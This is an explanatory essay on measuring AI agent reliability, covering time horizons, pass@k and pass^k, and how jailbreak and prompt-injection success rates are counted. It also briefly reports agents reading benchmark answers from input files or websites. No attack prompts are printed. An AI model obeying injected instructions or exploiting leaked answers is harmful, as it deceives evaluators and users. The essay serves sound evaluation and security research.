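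Long horizons are much less certain than short ones. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on that set, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the set had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If this applied to the new tasks too, an estimate of 27 hours could correspond to a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the robustness check.

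### Ord's half-life

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses, so a user needs to know how the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard, which means that for each minute of human work in a task, it has the same chance of failing, however much it has already completed. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

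success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks completes a quarter of 54-hour tasks. This is the step formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about 8.7 hours for this agent, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, or about 23.5 minutes.

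Ord found that this curve fit METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord took the fit as a sign that tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The last inference is weak, because an agent that catches nine in ten of its errors throughout a task would also have a constant, though lower, hazard rate.

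METR's published 80% horizons allow a direct comparison. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

Ord considered the gap for Claude to be within the margin of error, which is reasonable when looking at one model. But the constant-hazard figure is too high for all three models, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The three results are not fully independent, since the models attempted many of the same tasks.

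The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. The next table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon. For METR's curve, β is about 0.81, the value that matches GPT-5's two horizons. Newer models may have a different β.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54 hours | 104 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
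| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two curves differ by a factor of about four at 99%, and neither figure was measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of tasks are impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

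The gaps in the first table suggest that agents fail more often than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones, as if the hazard fell during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how opinion moved in this direction. Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve in which a shape value of 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling one. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value near 0.37. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates systematically decline as a task goes on.

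But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks of each length have a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent completes 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole mixture, the four-hour rate would be 56% squared, or 31%, so the hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. By four hours, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and its remaining successes are mostly on the easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

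Zhao proves that for any agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which includes o3 and GPT-5, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, because each task appears at only one length.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much success rates vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. If it had an even chance on every such task, all six runs of a task would succeed only 1.6% of the time.

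Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older dataset. In the newer dataset, they pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up within a task or that tasks that take people longer become disproportionately harder for agents. Zhao suggests cutting the same task to several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

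Until someone does this, the constant-hazard model is good enough for a rough estimate of the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon. It can't be used to identify what goes wrong inside a task, and it is a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

### One improvement, several rates of progress

Suppose an agent's step error rate halves with each new version, and that errors are independent and fatal.

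| Version | Steps right | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 2 | 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 3 | 99.75% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |
| 4 | 99.875% | 88% | 29% | 554 steps |

Progress per step is slowing to a halt. Progress on 100-step tasks is substantial but slowing, while progress on 1,000-step tasks is accelerating. The horizon doubles each time. All four columns describe the same agents, so a claim that progress is slowing or speeding up means little unless it states the unit.

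Under a constant hazard, requiring higher reliability delays when the horizon reaches a given length but doesn't change how fast it grows. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about six months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 22 months after. Using the older doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated delays of about one year and four years.

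Measuring in hours of human time adds a further complication, because multiplying the time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of a task for AI vary freely with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A generation of models that advanced through the two-to-30-minute range would show a large jump in time horizon without having improved unusually fast.

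*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that a benchmark score may show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Time horizons were meant to avoid this problem, and partly do, because hours are a familiar unit with a meaning outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian's result suggests that the doubling time still depends partly on the tasks.

Measured reliability also depends on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons based on METR's tasks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. The METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Some of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR-based horizons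 from another capability index, and some could come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole, and the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

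## One run or many: success once against success every time

An agent that completes a task on one run may fail it on the next. Its score therefore depends on whether the error unit is a run or a task and, if it is a task, whether the agent must succeed at least once or every time.

Pass@1 is the average success rate for single runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark reports the average of each score over its tasks. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the task's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k.

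Pass@k can make almost anything look good. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a 20-sided die on which only one number counts as a success. The die succeeds on 5% of rolls, but its pass@100 is 99.4%.

How far the scores diverge depends on how failures are spread over the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on each task in benchmark A 75% of the time. In B, it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds on each of the others 50% of the time. In C, it always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest.

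| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% | 56% | 10% |
| B | 75% | 88% | 99.8% | 63% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A has the best pass@k and the worst pass^k, so the ranking of two agents with the same pass@1 can reverse depending on whether the user needs one success or success every time. This happens because the agents' failures cluster differently, as with the memos. When failures fall on the same few tasks, more tasks have a perfect record, but retrying helps less.

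If p̄ is the average success rate, pass^k lies between p̄^k and p̄. It can't be lower than p̄^k because the curve x^k bends upward, so tasks with above-average success rates add more to the average than the others take away. For k = 2, pass^k exceeds p̄^k by exactly the variance of the success rates between tasks. In B this variance is 0.0625, so pass^2 is 0.75² + 0.0625, or 62.5%, shown as 63% in the table.

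Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs and therefore has a 42% chance of passing three in a row. The 42% figure is correct for A, but pass^3 is 56% in B and 75% in C. These figures are for repeated runs of the same task, but the agent's chance of handling all of eight requests picked at random from a large pool is 10% in all three benchmarks.

### Estimating the scores from a few runs

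Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the c successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the unbiased estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

One estimate of pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed, is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n runs, gives 0.8³, or about 51%.

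The plug-in estimate is too high on average because c/n varies by chance, and raising it to a power enlarges the overestimates more than the underestimates. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, pass^3 is 12.5%. Over many sets of five runs, the plug-in estimate averages 20%, while the unbiased one averages 12.5%. For pass@k, the corresponding shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

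Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, defines pass^k by the plug-in formula. In the post's example of 70 successes in 100 runs, the formula gives 34.3%, close to the unbiased estimate of 33.9%. With seven successes in ten runs, it would still give 34.3%, but the unbiased estimate would be only 29.2%.

Raising a benchmark's overall pass@1 to the power k usually underestimates pass^k, because it ignores the variation between tasks. Testers also need at least k runs per task to estimate pass^k without making an assumption about how success rates vary. Five runs, for example, are too few for pass^8.

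### Where pass^k came from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. A run succeeds if the final database matches the task's only correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. The customer's request is the same in every run of a task, but its wording varies, so pass^k also tests whether the agent can handle different phrasings.

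The best agent, based on the now old GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent was inconsistent, but far less so than its average success rate alone would suggest, because many of its failures were on the same tasks.

A perfect pass^8 wouldn't prove that an agent follows the rules. Yao and colleagues note that a run can pass even if the agent processed a return without asking the customer to confirm it. *T1-Bench* (2026), which reports both pass@k and pass^k, is stricter. An agent has to make every expected tool call with the right parameters and get exactly matching outputs, so a run that reaches the right result in another way can fail.

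*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test for Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate robustness from accuracy. The result is the chance that two more runs succeed, given that one already has. But the ratio still depends on accuracy. If all tasks are equally hard, it is 81% for an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs and 25% for one that succeeds in 50%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

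The most detailed study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The second was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors such as wrong answers in the key.

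Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
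| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no rule violation, and how severe the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups, using only the Brier score for predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

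Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, describes the same pattern for the latest models added: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

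Comparing the two trends gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because reliability has less room to rise than accuracy. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is already at least 0.84 for every agent, so even large improvements in models could raise robustness only slightly.

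The separate measures are more informative. Agents coped well with tool failures, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. They chose similar actions from run to run but carried them out in a different order. Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.54 on discrimination, and random confidence ratings would score 0.5, so a user would learn almost nothing from its stated confidence about which results to check.

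Outcome consistency needs more care, since an agent can be consistent by always failing. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. This may be part of the reason why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers' own explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more.

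The formula corrects one in the preprint, where the researchers divided an estimate of the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. Their estimate was the kind used to infer the variance of a wider population, so it was n/(n − 1) times the observed variance. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the software replaced the resulting negative score with 0. A task with four successes in five thus scored the same as one with three. In effect, the old score was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

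The new score uses the observed variance and falls smoothly from 1 to 0. It is fine as a description of five particular runs, but as an estimate of future behavior it has the same kind of bias as the plug-in formula. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2.

The researchers also fixed the software that agents used to work on GAIA, after finding that agents could read the correct answers in an input file or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. The results are still limited by the small number of airline tasks, since each of the 26 counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also ran the models at temperature zero, the least random setting, wherever the developer allowed it, so agents may be less consistent at the settings that maximize their accuracy.

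### Does repeatability fall on longer tasks?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measures how reliability changes with task length. The researchers wrote 396 tasks in code editing, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two software setups, for 23,392 runs in total.

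In the standard setup, average pass@1 was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% as tasks got longer. On a score that gives partial credit, code editing fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Giving the agents a notepad for their own observations helped no model on long tasks and made six worse.

The ranking of models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was first on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, and fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were nearly tied on the shortest tasks, but on the longest Llama led by 54.5% to 34.3%. Khanal and colleagues describe such changes as a difference between capability and reliability, but both rankings are based on pass@1. They define a curve of pass^k against task length, but their tables give only pass@1 and partial credit. The results therefore show that success on short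 tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones, but provide little evidence about whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again.

The same problem affects the paper's "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. It was at least 2.37 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the others. The researchers treat a high value as a sign of capability, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%, so a model that drops from 91% to 73% will show a rise in variance whatever the cause. Calculating the factor from average success rates alone gives 2.35 for GLM-4.5 Air (2.37 in the paper) and 2.8 for Kimi K2.5 (2.48 in the paper), so the factor adds little to pass@1.

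Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. They support this with two weak models. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as four short ones, predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, and observe 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models do better on long tasks than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, has a predicted success rate of 74% and an observed rate of 84.8%.

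### When retries make repeatability less important

Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeatability is worth measuring as long as agents still fail some tasks. An agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to debug and to deploy safely than one that fails on different tasks each time. They address the objection that measuring repeatability becomes redundant as accuracy rises, replying that this is true only when an agent always succeeds and is therefore perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

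The accuracy a model needs depends on how often the same task comes up. At 75% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 10% to 75%. At 99% accuracy, it must be between 92% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds little. But pass^100 at 99% accuracy can be anywhere from 37% to 99%, which is one reason some uses require 99.9% accuracy or better.

A stronger objection is that an inconsistent agent is no problem if someone can check its output and try again. With a perfect check and two attempts, the agent in benchmark A completes 94% of tasks, while the agent in C completes only 75%. Inconsistency is an advantage here because a retry can succeed on a task that failed at random.

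Repeated attempts help much less when there is no way to check which one is right. In an early study of code generation, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each of 164 programming problems. A single solution was right for 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of the 100 was right for 77.5%. When the researchers had to pick one solution without running the tests, and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%, which is only about a sixth of the gain they could have had with the tests.

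An imperfect check also limits the gain. Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and a share f of the wrong ones, and the agent tries again until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is then

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If f is 10%, this is 97% for an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs, but 34% for one that succeeds on 5%. Allowing more attempts doesn't change either figure. Brooker therefore accepts pass@k only for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no people in the loop, and wants testers to justify each use.

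Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say moderate reliability can be enough for coding assistants and similar tools, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. When the agent's output is the final action, nobody is there to catch a failure. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also agree that consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time.

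Pass@k therefore suits work in which one success is enough and easy to recognize, such as writing code with thorough tests. The k should be the number of attempts the user will actually make. Testers should also check that their settings match those in use. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, so a developer who quotes the best pass@1 and the best pass@100 may be describing the model at two different temperatures.

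Pass^k suits agents that handle the same request again and again and can't take back what they do. An airline agent that approves a refund on three runs and denies the identical request on two treats customers unequally, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could expose the company to legal liability. (Security tests reverse the roles, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success.)

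For a customer with a single request, though, the chance of a failure is 1 − pass@1, which is 25% in all three benchmarks. A high pass^k helps that customer only if the company uses it to decide which tasks to give the agent. In C, the company's staff could take the quarter of tasks that always fail, and the agent could handle the rest without errors. This wouldn't work in A, because no group of tasks there always fails.

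## Attacks counted per attempt, per scenario and per budget

Security testers report a model's failures as an attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt, per scenario or per behavior. The rate per attempt is the share of individual tries that work. The rate per scenario within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k tries works, which is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. The rate per behavior is the share of forbidden behaviors, such as leaking a password, that testers got the model to perform at least once by any method they tried.

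Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of ten behaviors, and ten attempts succeed, all on the same behavior. The success rate is 1% per attempt and 10% per behavior. They then make another 100 attempts at each behavior with a weaker method, which succeeds once on each of two other behaviors. Across both methods, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.6%, while the share of behaviors with at least one success rises to 30%.

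An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts, by the formula for pass@k. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They examine a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG, on the same model. The researchers generated one response per request for GCG. For their own method they generated 392, using 49 sampling settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising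 one. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single attempt succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing attack success rates counted in different ways is like comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers estimate different things. The researchers treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability in a wider population. Testers can define that probability only by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests they want to generalize to, and what resources the attacker has. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if they were known exactly. The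 second, measurement validity, means that the test measures those probabilities without systematic bias.

To see how much the number of attempts mattered, they sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because successes were spread over more requests, as with pass@k. The original study's conclusion that some settings make models more vulnerable was mostly untrue when success was measured per attempt.

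They also checked a large study that compared 17 jailbreak methods, each given about 50 attempts, with a baseline of plain requests given one attempt. When they gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, the success rate on one of the study's safest models was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and many of the others less than 60%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because different judges scored success, but most of the best method's apparent advantage over the baseline could have come from the extra attempts.

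Even when the number of attempts is equal, the requests in a category may not fit its label. The same study reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the study's ten requests in that category and found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven arguably would, and complying with the other two would not.

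The judge, usually another model, can also bias a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate is on average

(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of failures flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems actually succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge flags as successful 76% of successes and 16% of failures for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

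A judge raises more false alarms when there are more attempts to grade, just as a factuality grader does when answers are longer. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and whose errors are independent, will report a breach within 392 attempts for almost every request, even if the model never complied.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that many published rankings are unsupported, though this doesn't prove the rankings wrong. Outsiders often can't repair them, they find, because papers define their rates ambiguously and few researchers log results in enough detail. They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare like with like, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and method.

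### Small test sets and unequal budgets

Rankings can also be unreliable because the test sets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak sets contain 100 to 500 requests, and that researchers often use only some of them, in one case 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Extra attempts on the same requests do little to narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which requests happened to be in the set.

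Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack against one model while varying small details of the setup, such as the chat template and the numerical precision. Among reasonable setups that included a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They list mixing single-attempt and many-attempt rates as a common fault.

Giving every method the same budget requires deciding whether to count attempts or computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG uses 256,000 forward passes (single computations of a model's next-token predictions) per request before it generates the one response that is counted. Generation Exploitation generates 392 responses per request, which take 196,000 forward passes at the 500 tokens per response that they assume. It therefore makes 392 times as many attempts as GCG but uses somewhat less computation.

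In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose counting calls to the target model. Every attack has to make these calls, outsiders can count them even when they can't see how much computation a model uses, and operators can limit them. The success rate at budget B is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B calls. They retested 11 methods this way and plotted the rate for every budget up to 100 calls.

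Of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack method TAP succeeded on 60.5% within five calls, compared with 43.5% for another method, BoN. Within 100 calls, BoN was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The gap at five calls is too large to be chance, but the gap at 100 is only nine requests and could be. Each attack stops once it succeeds, and TAP averaged 16.2 calls per request against 27.4 for BoN. Dividing successes by calls gives 5.6% for TAP and 3.5% for BoN, so TAP is ahead per attempt even with the 100-call budget.

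The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of the models under attack. Within 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests to GPT-4o and 22.5% of requests to one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. BoN succeeded on 54.5% and 71.0%. Per behavior under any method, the two are almost equally weak, because the most successful of the 11 methods reached at least 97% on both. (Both models are now old.)

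A limit on target calls doesn't account for all the computation an attack uses. The method that needed the fewest target calls made heavy use of the attacker's own model, so He and colleagues report calls to that model separately instead of adding them to the target calls.

### Prompt injection: from one attempt to fifteen

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

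OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes a figure of 8.5%, but it measures something else. Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across behaviors, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A chart in the card also shows the rates for one and ten attempts, but the text gives numbers only for 15.

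If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 15-attempt success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol would imply rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so these are lower bounds. If every attack succeeded in some scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, the per-attempt rates would equal the 15-attempt rates. The per-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% for Astra and from 2.1% to 27.0% for Sol. These ranges overlap, so the 15-attempt figures alone don't prove that Astra is safer per attempt, though it very probably is.

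Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates for both one and 15 attempts on a related Gray Swan test, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, so we can check whether attempts are independent. Sol's rate was 20.0% within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, that would imply a rate of 1.5% per attempt, but the measured rate was 3.1%, about twice as high.

The table shows the reverse calculation and adds figures for two older models, Opus 4.5 (reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and Opus 4.6 (reported by VentureBeat).

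| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted under independence | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The prediction is too high in every row. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because by then the attacker has succeeded in the easy scenarios and has little chance in the rest.

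The rate per attempt also depends on which attacks are counted. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% in the competition, but 4.7% in the test that The Decoder describes, which used attacks known to be strong. A competition counts every attempt, including clumsy first tries. For the test in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic chose attacks that worked on several models. It warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was a target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar warning about Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trained against Claude models.

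OpenAI's own prompt injection test counts individual queries. The share that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's test, success within 15 attempts became only about three times rarer. The unit explains little of this difference, because if attempts are independent, Gray Swan's figures convert to a factor of 3.5 for single attempts. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also built its own test on GPT-Red.

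### Both rates in one system card

Anthropic's card also reports tests in which Shade made 200 attempts in every scenario, and gives the results per attempt and per scenario. The table's last column divides the number of successful attempts by the number of scenarios breached. All rows show results without additional safeguards.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successes per breached scenario |
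|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.5 |
| Computer use | Opus 5, with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 15 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 6 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 16 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 29 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8, without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 | 19 |

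Opus 5 is about equally vulnerable per attempt in coding and in computer use, but Shade breached 33% of the coding scenarios and 7% of the computer-use scenarios. If the computer-use attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, Shade would have breached about nine of the 14 scenarios instead of one.

Thinking appears to hurt Opus 4.8 when attacks are counted per attempt but help it when they are counted per scenario. This reversal depends on two scenarios and may well be due to chance. One breached scenario out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 34%, however many attempts Shade makes in each scenario.

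The unit also affects how useful a safeguard appears. Anthropic's probes, which inspect material before the model acts on it, cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 with thinking from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use, but the number of scenarios breached rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance. A count of scenarios breached after 200 attempts can hardly reflect the effect of a partial safeguard. If 14% of attempts succeed in a scenario and a filter stops nine in ten of those, an attacker with 200 independent tries still has a 94% chance of getting through at least once.

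Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and could retry freely. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and each retry increases the chance that someone notices.

### Matching the unit to the attacker

An agent that happens to open a web page with a hidden instruction faces a single attempt, so the rate per attempt is the right measure, provided the test attacks resemble those on the web. Rates from attacks selected for their strength will be too high for this purpose. Anthropic points out that one planted text can affect every agent that reads it. Copies of the same model will probably react to it in similar ways, so a rate of 0.2% could mean that most planted texts fool almost no agents and a rare one fools many.

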